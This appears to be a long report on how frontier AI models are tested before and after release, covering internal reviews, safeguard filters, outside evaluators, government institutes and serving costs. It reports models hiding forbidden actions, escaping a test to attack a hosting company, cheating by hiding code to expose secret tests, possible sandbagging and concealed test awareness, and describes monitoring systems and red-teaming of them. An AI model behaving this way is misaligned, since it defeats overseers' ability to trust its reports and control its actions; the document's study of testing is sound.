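One reason is that the behaviours were rare. In fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions, early versions did something they appeared to know was forbidden and then tried to hide it. If a behaviour has probability p in each interaction, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent interactions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 in 100,000, testers have about a 10% chance of seeing it in 10,000 interactions and need about 300,000 for a 95% chance. This calculation assumes that the tests provoke the behaviour as often as real work does.

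That assumption was doubtful here because the incidents tended to happen in long sessions on networked computers, and Anthropic's automated auditor has trouble simulating very long sessions convincingly. Restricting access to a small group made the review safer but reduced the variety of tasks the model was given. The deadline also led testers to concentrate on the most blatant failures.

A one-day review can show whether a model will readily steal its own weights or often lies about its work, but not what it does on the third day of a difficult job. Anthropic still thinks the review was worthwhile and plans to repeat it, with rehearsals on earlier checkpoints and more tests inside real agent software. Anthropic used the review only to decide whether staff could use Mythos Preview, and testing for the partner release lasted much longer.

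OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also describes internal use as a separate stage between sandboxed research and external deployment, with its own alignment tests and close monitoring.

### Why safeguards take longer than measurement

Testers need only a few convincing demonstrations to show that a model is dangerous, but safeguards have to work against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, without interfering with ordinary use.

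To train a filter that blocks dangerous requests, staff need examples of requests to block and of harmless requests that look similar, such as a vaccine researcher's question about a virus. Few people know enough to write or check the difficult examples.

Staff then have to reduce false positives, the harmless requests that the filter blocks. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, and 100 of them are dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the others will stop 95 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. A more lenient filter would block fewer harmless requests but let more dangerous ones through. To improve both numbers, staff usually need better examples and another round of training. If they measured only the dangerous requests that got through, a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe. Ryan's *Anthropic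 Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* summarises a November 2026 post in which Anthropic recommends measuring both kinds of error.

Red-teaming adds more rounds of testing. When a tester finds a way past the filter, staff have to fix the filter, then check that the fix works and hasn't raised the number of false positives.

Monitoring needs people and computing power for as long as the model is in use. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's new monitoring system for training and internal testing. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams must pause the activity unless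 they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

With Astra, for example, OpenAI took a few days to decide that the model might be Critical, but eleven days after the announcement, a significant number of its training and testing jobs were still on hold while staff moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. These delays were due partly to Astra and partly to an incident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

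Developers can prepare safeguards in advance and reuse them. Anthropic already had filters for biological weapons, so it could improve them for Mythos Preview instead of building new ones. Long delays are more likely when models become dangerous in ways that existing safeguards don't cover well, as happened with cybersecurity in 2026. Google also planned to keep working on Argon's guardrails between giving the model to cybersecurity partners and releasing it widely, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*.

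### Can automation shorten the tests?

Developers can now automate much of their safety testing, so a shorter test period need not mean weaker testing. Some of the best evidence comes from Anthropic's search for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. The company runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders to find them, with hundreds of participants. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that could match their combined efforts on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met the goal in October, nearly three months early. It had compared an automated system with bounties on its biological-weapons filters that ran between April and September. Anthropic judged its own success, but if the result holds up, a developer could replace months of outside attacks with a run of the automated system,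 however long that takes.

Automation also makes it easier to test the model that will be released, because a company can repeat an automated test on every checkpoint, including the final one. Anthropic's human trials used an earlier version. More computers can run more tests at once, as in the 24-hour review. A team that tests throughout training might have little left to do at the end, and ten days of automated testing could produce better evidence than a month of slower work on an outdated checkpoint.

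The main objection is that some tests don't get faster with more computers. Anthropic's biologists needed their 16 hours however much hardware the company had. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview attempt the virology task in five automated runs, which averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the people using the model averaged. Automated runs can therefore replace part of the trial, but they can't measure how much the model helps a person.

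Long tasks pose a similar problem. Even if a thousand computers run tasks at once, a three-day task still takes three days. According to Fortune, the models in the Hugging Face incident reportedly worked independently for days, so tests that end after an hour would miss much of what such models can do. A model's behavior can change even over an ordinary conversation. Anthropic warns in its November post that a model may respond well to a harmful user's first message but badly by the fifth.

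Models also recognise tests. Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. The company thinks this rate is low enough that, together with its other evidence, it understands the model reasonably well. But if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, running more tests mostly produces more examples of good behaviour. Testers can suppress this awareness or use more realistic material. Anthropic did both in its 24-hour review, which still missed the worst incidents.

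The case for automation is strongest for jailbreaks because it is fairly easy to check whether the filter let a dangerous answer through. The case is much weaker for what agents do over long periods of real work, where Anthropic learned more from weeks of monitored use than from its quick tests. A developer could reasonably spend less time looking for jailbreaks and keep the period of internal use as long as before.

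In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the main purpose is to slow AI self-improvement. The rule would also give testers two weeks with a new model before it can influence the next one.

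## How long outside evaluators get

A developer's own staff can test a checkpoint as soon as it exists, but outside evaluators have to wait until the developer gives them access, and they usually have to finish before a launch date they had no part in choosing. The best-known private group is METR, a nonprofit that began as the Alignment Research Center team that ran the GPT-4 tests. Others include Apollo Research, a British organisation, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. Government institutes also test models before launch, under separate agreements.

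### Before the first test

An evaluator first needs a contract. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what it published. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would look only for confidential material, and it changed none of its conclusions after their review (METR, 2026). But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR asked readers not to treat its work as formal oversight.

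The evaluator also has to protect the model from theft. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole one of METR's access keys in 2026 and later probed its public systems. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive. Still, such incidents give developers a reason to delay sharing an unreleased model.

Many outside evaluators reach the model through an API, a connection that lets their software send it requests. The developer can cap how many requests they send at once, and this cap can matter more than the number of days of access. For example, 1,000 runs of eight hours each take 160 hours, or almost a week without a break, if the developer allows 50 runs at a time, but only 40 hours if it allows 200.

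OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails. It also answered a questionnaire and supplied a guide to setting up Codex, its coding agent. METR could read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

Access to a model's reasoning affects what a test can establish. When METR tested o3 in April 2025, it had limited information about the model and warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" (doing badly on purpose). A few more days with o3 would probably not have made up for the missing information. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, cites METR's warning in its case for giving EU evaluators deeper access. When METR tested GPT-5, four months after o3, it used AI to review the model's reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was probably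 not sandbagging and exposed many cases of cheating. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading.

### The disclosed windows

The blogger miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the access times that developers and evaluators have published, mostly in system cards and METR's reports. An AI model did much of the compiling and miclchen spot-checked the result, so individual figures may be wrong. The table draws on that list, except for the GPT-5.6 Sol row, which comes from METR. The last column converts each period into weekdays.

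| Model and launch | Evaluator | Disclosed time | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work took one week | About 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 10 to 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, with access from four weeks before launch | 15 of work, up to 20 of access |
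| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo | Less than a week | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo | No length, but the first checkpoint came 12 days before launch | 8 at most |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, from 2 to 9 April | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026 | METR | No length in METR's summary | Unknown |

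Developers usually don't disclose how long outside evaluators have access to a model. For GPT-4, for example, OpenAI published when it began recruiting outside experts but not how long any of them had the model. The access periods in the table may therefore not be typical. Companies may be more likely to publish long ones, although several in the table are short enough to reflect badly on the developer.

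Access time also differs from working time. An evaluator who gets a model a week before launch may lose a day to a faulty connection and two more to writing up the results. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and worked for three weeks. It's unclear whether it still had access when OpenAI launched the model on 7 August. The two figures for o3 may differ because OpenAI counted only working days, since three weeks contain 15.

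A few outsiders seem to have had much longer. OpenAI's red-teamers started on GPT-4o in early March 2024, about two and a half months before its launch, but that is the period for the whole group, and individual testers may have had far less. Google gave outside testers "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Microsoft's red team also spent several weeks on GPT-5, with more than 70 experts, though Microsoft is hardly an outsider because it is OpenAI's largest investor.

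### What evaluators lose in a week

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Apollo had received one checkpoint on Saturday 24 January and another on Monday 26 January. It then declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take "a significant amount of time" to develop. Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest.

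Apollo probably made the more honest choice by declining to run its existing tests and publish the scores. Readers could easily have mistaken a good score on an unsuitable test for proof that the model was safe. Anthropic launched the model anyway, so Apollo's verdict didn't determine the launch date.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body that the developers run, lists several purposes for outside assessment, including trying methods the developer hasn't used and adding people when the developer has too few. A week may be enough for extra people to run a finished set of tests, but it is rarely enough to invent a method, which is harder for a developer to get from its own staff. A week is also too short for a human trial like the one Anthropic ran with biologists.

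Evaluators also need time to make sense of strange results. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it hid code in its draft submissions to expose the secret tests. METR's estimate was about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, when it excluded those runs.

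METR considers none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and benchmark scores from OpenAI. METR thinks the wording of tasks and prompts affects how much a model cheats, so more time might have helped by allowing it to rewrite them and rerun the tests.

Apollo, which also had early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, found that the model mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 had, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The model may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without saying so. The second explanation is much more worrying, but counting mentions can't show which is correct.

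Even a clear finding is of limited use if it comes too late. METR finished testing o1-preview three days before its launch, and gave OpenAI preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before its launch. In six days, a developer can adjust a filter, rewrite part of the system card or postpone the launch, but it can't do another round of training and repeat the tests. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, said in 2024 that without hard constraints, companies can persuade themselves that they need to cut testing "a little bit short" to stay in the race (Mint, *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*).

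### Twenty working days

In a passage that miclchen quotes, the EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls at least 20 business days for evaluation "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluations, describes the same period as often necessary for "substantially novel systems".

None of the working periods in the table reaches the benchmark of 20 weekdays. GPT-5 comes closest with 15, though METR had the model for exactly 20 if it kept access until the day before launch. METR had five weekdays with o1-preview.

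"Most" and "often" allow for exceptions. An evaluator who tested a similar model two months ago can reuse the same tests and may learn most of what matters in a few days. This best justifies a short evaluation when the model is a small update, but it is a weak justification when the model's new abilities are the reason for testing it.

Giving outside evaluators a full 20 days need not delay a launch by 20 days. In the earlier schedule, post-training ends in week 8, the documents take a week after the final tests, and serving work ends in week 12. If outsiders get four weeks with the final model instead of two, the documents are ready in week 13 and the launch slips by one week. If serving work had ended in week 9, the launch would slip by two weeks, from week 11 to week 13.

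Developers can avoid even this delay by giving evaluators an earlier checkpoint, but then the evaluators test a different model from the one that launches. A reassuring result may not apply to the final model, although a worrying one probably still does. METR had an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and SecureBio split its eight days between two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5.

The obvious compromise is to give evaluators several weeks with an early checkpoint to build and debug their tests, then a few days with the final one to repeat them. METR may have had a similar arrangement for GPT-5, since the checkpoint it received on 10 July was only the first. With Opus 4.6, evaluators were closer to the worst case, because their window was short and the checkpoint changed two days into it.

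### Evaluators inside the company

These windows all end at launch, but a model can do harm before then. Mythos Preview's worst incidents, for example, happened during internal use. METR argued in January 2025 that pre-deployment testing was an inadequate framework for managing such risks. By November, METR (2025) was planning periodic assessments of whole companies.

METR tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026, on dates not tied to a launch. The companies gave METR more non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier projects, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring of its agents, and METR later did the same at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

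In a longer study, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic provided figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing power, forecasts for future models, and interviews with staff. The full list is in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's report. METR also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. Three of them had finished their training runs between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, so METR was learning about models that might be months from a launch.

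METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's benchmark index, the rate had risen 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Staff guessed that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

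Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 in its Haiku 5.5 system card. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, but its confidence interval contains 1.7, so the two estimates don't really conflict. The study was more valuable as an outside check on the company's account. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the report alongside Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and thought the company had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. An evaluator with access to one model for one week would have had little basis for that conclusion.

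Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of what METR had found most useful, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could disclose the redactions, but it acknowledged that readers would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote "We redacted a lot" in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is serious, but outsiders can't easily tell which one explains a given redaction.

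McCandlish also said that this study was separate from Anthropic's embedded evaluator programme, which the company announced on 15 October. Under that programme, six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems broadly similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories, such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR may say what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the redactions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. SecureBio does narrower reviews for Anthropic and needs permission to publish them.

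These terms restrict Anthropic more than those of the August study did. For instance, an analysis of research bottlenecks doesn't obviously fall into any category the company may now redact. Embedded evaluators also shouldn't need a new contract and new access for every model, so they would have more of any pre-launch window for testing.

The obvious weakness is that there are only six researchers. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks, but Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that banks get whole teams of examiners. He argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people would spend most of their capacity just keeping up with the internal documents. People who share an office with the staff they assess may also adopt the staff's assumptions.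 METR takes no payment from the companies but depends on them for access.

The model that customers will get still needs testing, even when a developer has embedded evaluators. METR carried out a pre-deployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, while its longer study at Anthropic was still under way. WPXI reported that Amodei, in his essay of 30 November, called for laws requiring both embedded evaluators and testing by government agencies or organisations they license.

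## Government institutes' access before launch

Governments also test frontier models before launch, under voluntary agreements like those developers have with METR and Apollo. Britain created its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. The United States set up a counterpart the same year, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after President Trump ordered officials on 29 September 2026 to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

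The US institute, now called CAISI, announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. NIST, its parent agency, records that it also ran a joint pre-deployment test with the British institute when both still had "Safety" in their names. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the new administration's priorities.

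NIST's announcement gives no minimum testing period and mentions no power to stop a launch. It describes the agreements as a way to share information and encourage "voluntary product improvements". CAISI has no permanent legal standing because Congress has not passed a law to establish it. AISI's testing is also voluntary. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes a letter in which AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, credits "trusted relationships" for its access.

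### One test, from checkpoint to feedback

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic launched on Monday 24 November 2025, has one of the more detailed public timetables. AISI tested it for eight days, starting on Thursday 13 November, according to the system card passages that miclchen collected. CAISI had a one-week window, which included at least two or three days of red-teaming. If the eight days include the 13th, AISI finished on Thursday 20 November, which left Anthropic one weekday to respond before the launch.

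A CAISI test starts when the developer hands over a model, often a version with reduced or no safeguards. CAISI staff then test it, and evaluators from other agencies may join them. Some of the work can take place in classified environments. Specialists from across the government give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the developer decides what to change.

CAISI's current mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, concentrates on cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It lists the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies as partners. If a model proposes a new way to keep a chemical weapon stable in storage, a private evaluator may be unable to check the answer because the relevant experiments are secret. A government specialist may know that somebody tried the method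 decades ago and that it failed, which would mean the answer is much less dangerous than a correct one, however expert it sounds.

Secrecy makes the institutes' feedback harder to use. A developer told only that its model did too well on a classified test may not know which ability to restrict. Outsiders also can't check whether the test was any good.

### Where the tests fall in the calendar

The table gives the government windows on miclchen's list.

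| Model and launch | AISI | CAISI | Place in the calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | Less than a week, with access from 22 September | No length given | At most the five weekdays before launch |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | 8 days from 13 November | One week | AISI finished one weekday before launch |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 3 working days | One week | Before launch, on undisclosed dates |

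All of these testing periods are well short of the 20 working days in the EU's code of practice. Anthropic also appears to have fitted them into a schedule it had already set. It described the Sonnet 4.5 test as "fairly short notice" with a "very rapid turnaround". CAISI got a week for both Opus models, and AISI's time fell by about half from one to the next. If the launch date had depended on how long the testers needed, the periods would probably have varied with how much there was to test, and a more capable model would seldom have got less time.

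Anthropic had only one weekday, which was too short to retrain Opus 4.5. NIST does not name any product that a developer improved, or any launch that a developer rescheduled, because of CAISI's tests. Developers may have fixed some of the problems CAISI found without announcing it. A government can also use what it learns to protect its own systems, even if the developer changes nothing.

There is less public information about later models. Mint reported that AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but didn't report how long the test lasted. Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model at all, explaining that it was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations".

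### The 30-day window

The US government widened its role on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days for models with advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified benchmarks to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

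The order makes this access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property. It also states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. A rejected May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray calls the order "voluntary in form" but notes that it still creates a government-managed review window (*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026).

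Officials met the 1 August deadline for the framework. However, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Developers may know the terms, but the public can't tell whether those terms let a tester ask for more time.

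Six technology companies signed a separate voluntary accord with the White House on 29 September. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These auditors will work for the companies, so the accord doesn't replace government testing.

CAISSI is poorly placed to do more. It has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and no permanent head, according to an Associated Press story in N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*. It still publishes some work, including a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with a task, which it released for public comment on 24 November (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)), though the story says it has stopped publishing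 its research. The more serious gap is the lack of reports on how safely particular models operate. Congress began asking in August why these had stopped.

### When a government test delays a launch

A voluntary test delays a launch only if the developer agrees to wait for it. In the earlier hypothetical schedule, post-training ends on day 56, the launch documents take a week after the final tests, and serving work ends on day 84. If the launch date is fixed at day 84, government testers can have the final model for at most 21 days, and the test causes no delay. If the developer has promised to let them finish, a test longer than 21 days delays the launch. The table applies that promise to the three test lengths proposed for the executive order.

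| Length of test | Documents ready | Launch | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Day 77 | Day 84 | None |
| 30 days | Day 93 | Day 93 | 9 days |
| 90 days | Day 153 | Day 153 | 69 days |

The developer could avoid the nine-day delay by handing over a checkpoint on day 47, before post-training ends, but the final model might behave differently from the checkpoint. The order's window ends when trusted partners get the model, so a long period of trusted access would add to these figures.

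GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of a government delaying a launch. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it was delaying the full public launch at the US government's request (The Straits Times, *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*). It gave Sol, the most powerful version, to about 20 government-approved partners (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). OpenAI expected to offer the models more broadly "in the coming weeks".

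None of these accounts mentions a failed test. Two White House offices had raised concerns, and officials reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to look for threats before hostile governments could use the models (Kundu, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*). The delay also covered Terra, a cheaper model that OpenAI said performed about as well as GPT-5.5. It's hard to see what new danger Terra posed if GPT-5.5 was already available, so the delay covered more than a test of new abilities would require.

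OpenAI agreed to this delay, but it may have had little choice. Earlier that month the government had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its frontier models, so OpenAI might have expected an order too if it refused. Sam Altman said he did not object to extensive safety testing but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. With Opus 4.5, the two institutes could test in the same two weeks. Under the request, a one-week British test would have had to follow a one-week American one. A developer with a fixed launch date could save a week by skipping the British test.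 Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had twice declined within a month to submit a model to AISI.

The administration reversed the request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Telegraph report in The Straits Times. US developers can again share models with AISI before release.

The GPT-5.6 delay shows that governments can hold up a launch without formal power to do so. The three Claude windows suggest that routine testing usually doesn't delay launches, because the testers work within the time they get. Objections to the GPT-5.6 delay therefore apply to political intervention, which could happen whether or not CAISI existed, rather than to pre-launch testing.

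### The dispute over mandatory testing

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed making the tests compulsory. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which must meet Federal Aviation Administration standards before they can carry passengers. Under his plan, a qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of compute for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse a release if the results showed unacceptable risk.

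Amodei had earlier favoured laws that only required companies to disclose their safety procedures and test results. He argues that regulators often know too little to write good rules, and that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take. He thinks Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit software flaws changed this.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the idea a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences in the United States. He argued that it would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and put the United States at a disadvantage to China, which would not impose the same limits. He also accused Anthropic of wanting rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Amodei replied that Anthropic designs its proposals to burden frontier companies and often to exempt smaller ones. Kahn (2026) reports both arguments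 in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*.

Sacks is right that queues can get very long, and a little arithmetic shows when. Suppose that models arrive at random times and a single team tests them one at a time, taking the same time over each. The average wait before a test begins is then

W = ρs / (2(1 − ρ))

where s is the length of a test and ρ is the share of the team's time that testing fills. If 12 models arrive each year and each takes four weeks, testing fills 48 of the 52 weeks, so ρ is 0.92. The average wait is 24 weeks in the long run, six times as long as the test itself. With a second team, and half the models going to each, ρ falls to 0.46 and the average wait to about 12 days. The queue therefore depends mostly on whether the testers have spare capacity, which a government has to pay for even when no model is waiting. An agency with CAISSI's present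 budget might well produce the queues that Sacks predicts.

A legal deadline would limit the wait directly. If testers had 30 days from delivery to object, and the launch could otherwise go ahead, the launch in the table above would slip by at most nine days unless they found a problem. However, an agency with too few staff would let some models through without a proper test, or object to a few just to gain time.

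Licensed private testers could add capacity faster than a government agency, especially if developers paid for the tests. But developers would then have a reason to choose the most lenient firm, and the government would need inspectors skilled enough to notice lax testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) instead proposes adding federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to the existing US framework as outside assessors. It objects that the NSA currently both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The research centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money. The paper acknowledges that another assessor would add time but considers the delay manageable.

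Kahn responds to the objection about China by saying that it already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, and that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material. Neither point answers the objection directly, because labelling rules don't delay a launch for testing and a nuclear stockpile isn't a consumer product. The length of the delay seems more important. A nine-day delay would do an American company little harm unless a Chinese rival was almost level with it, while a 24-week delay could make it lose much of its lead. Testing is already somewhat uneven. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai let anyone download, only after its release in June 2026. A US law could ban American companies from offering such a model, but it couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded.

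A better argument against Amodei's plan is that a government could block releases for political ends. In 2026 the administration pushed out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked CAISI to report to it informally. An administration hostile to one developer could delay that developer's model and let a competitor's through.

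Amodei anticipates this, and would limit the blocking power to his four risks and require protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Such limits would be easier to enforce if the tests and pass marks were public, but those in the current US framework are classified. The secrecy is partly justified, because a published test of cyberattack skills could help attackers and would soon end up in training data. Licensed private testers might offer some protection, because a developer that suspected political bias could take its model to a second firm, although it could also do this after a fair verdict.

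## Making the model affordable to serve

While testers examine a model, engineers work out how to run it for many customers at once. Training produces a very large file of weights. To turn it into a service, the developer needs chips with enough memory to hold the weights and software that shares those chips among thousands of conversations. The developer also has to keep the running cost low enough that customers will cover it.

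### Where the memory goes

The memory needed to hold a model's weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*. At two bytes each, that comes to 5,600 gigabytes. A common server holds eight Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so one copy of the model would need nine such servers just to hold its weights.

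Every conversation also needs memory. As the model processes each token, it stores intermediate results in a key-value cache, or KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for the next token. The cache grows with the length of the conversation, and as *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) explains, the memory left for it limits how many requests a server can handle at once. Older serving software wasted much of this memory because nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be. A method called PagedAttention allocates memory in small blocks as an answer grows, which cuts the waste to under 4% in most cases, according to *Beyond Binary Priorities* (2026).

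The server handles a request in two phases. In the first, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel. This takes a lot of arithmetic. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) notes that a single long prompt can keep a chip fully busy. In the second phase, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips read the weights and the cache from memory but do little arithmetic with them, so memory speed limits how fast the model can write.

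If the same machine processes prompts and generates answers, a long prompt from one user can delay everyone else's answers. Engineers can split the prompt into pieces and process them between decode steps, or they can use separate machines for prompt processing and decoding. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of cache management, warns that the benefit of separate machines depends on the mix of requests and the overhead of moving caches between machines.

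### Many users, slower answers

During decoding, the server can read the weights once and use them to generate the next token of many answers. This technique, called batching, is the main reason language models are affordable. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) describes continuous batching, in which new requests can join at any step and finished ones leave, so users don't have to wait for the longest answer in the batch.

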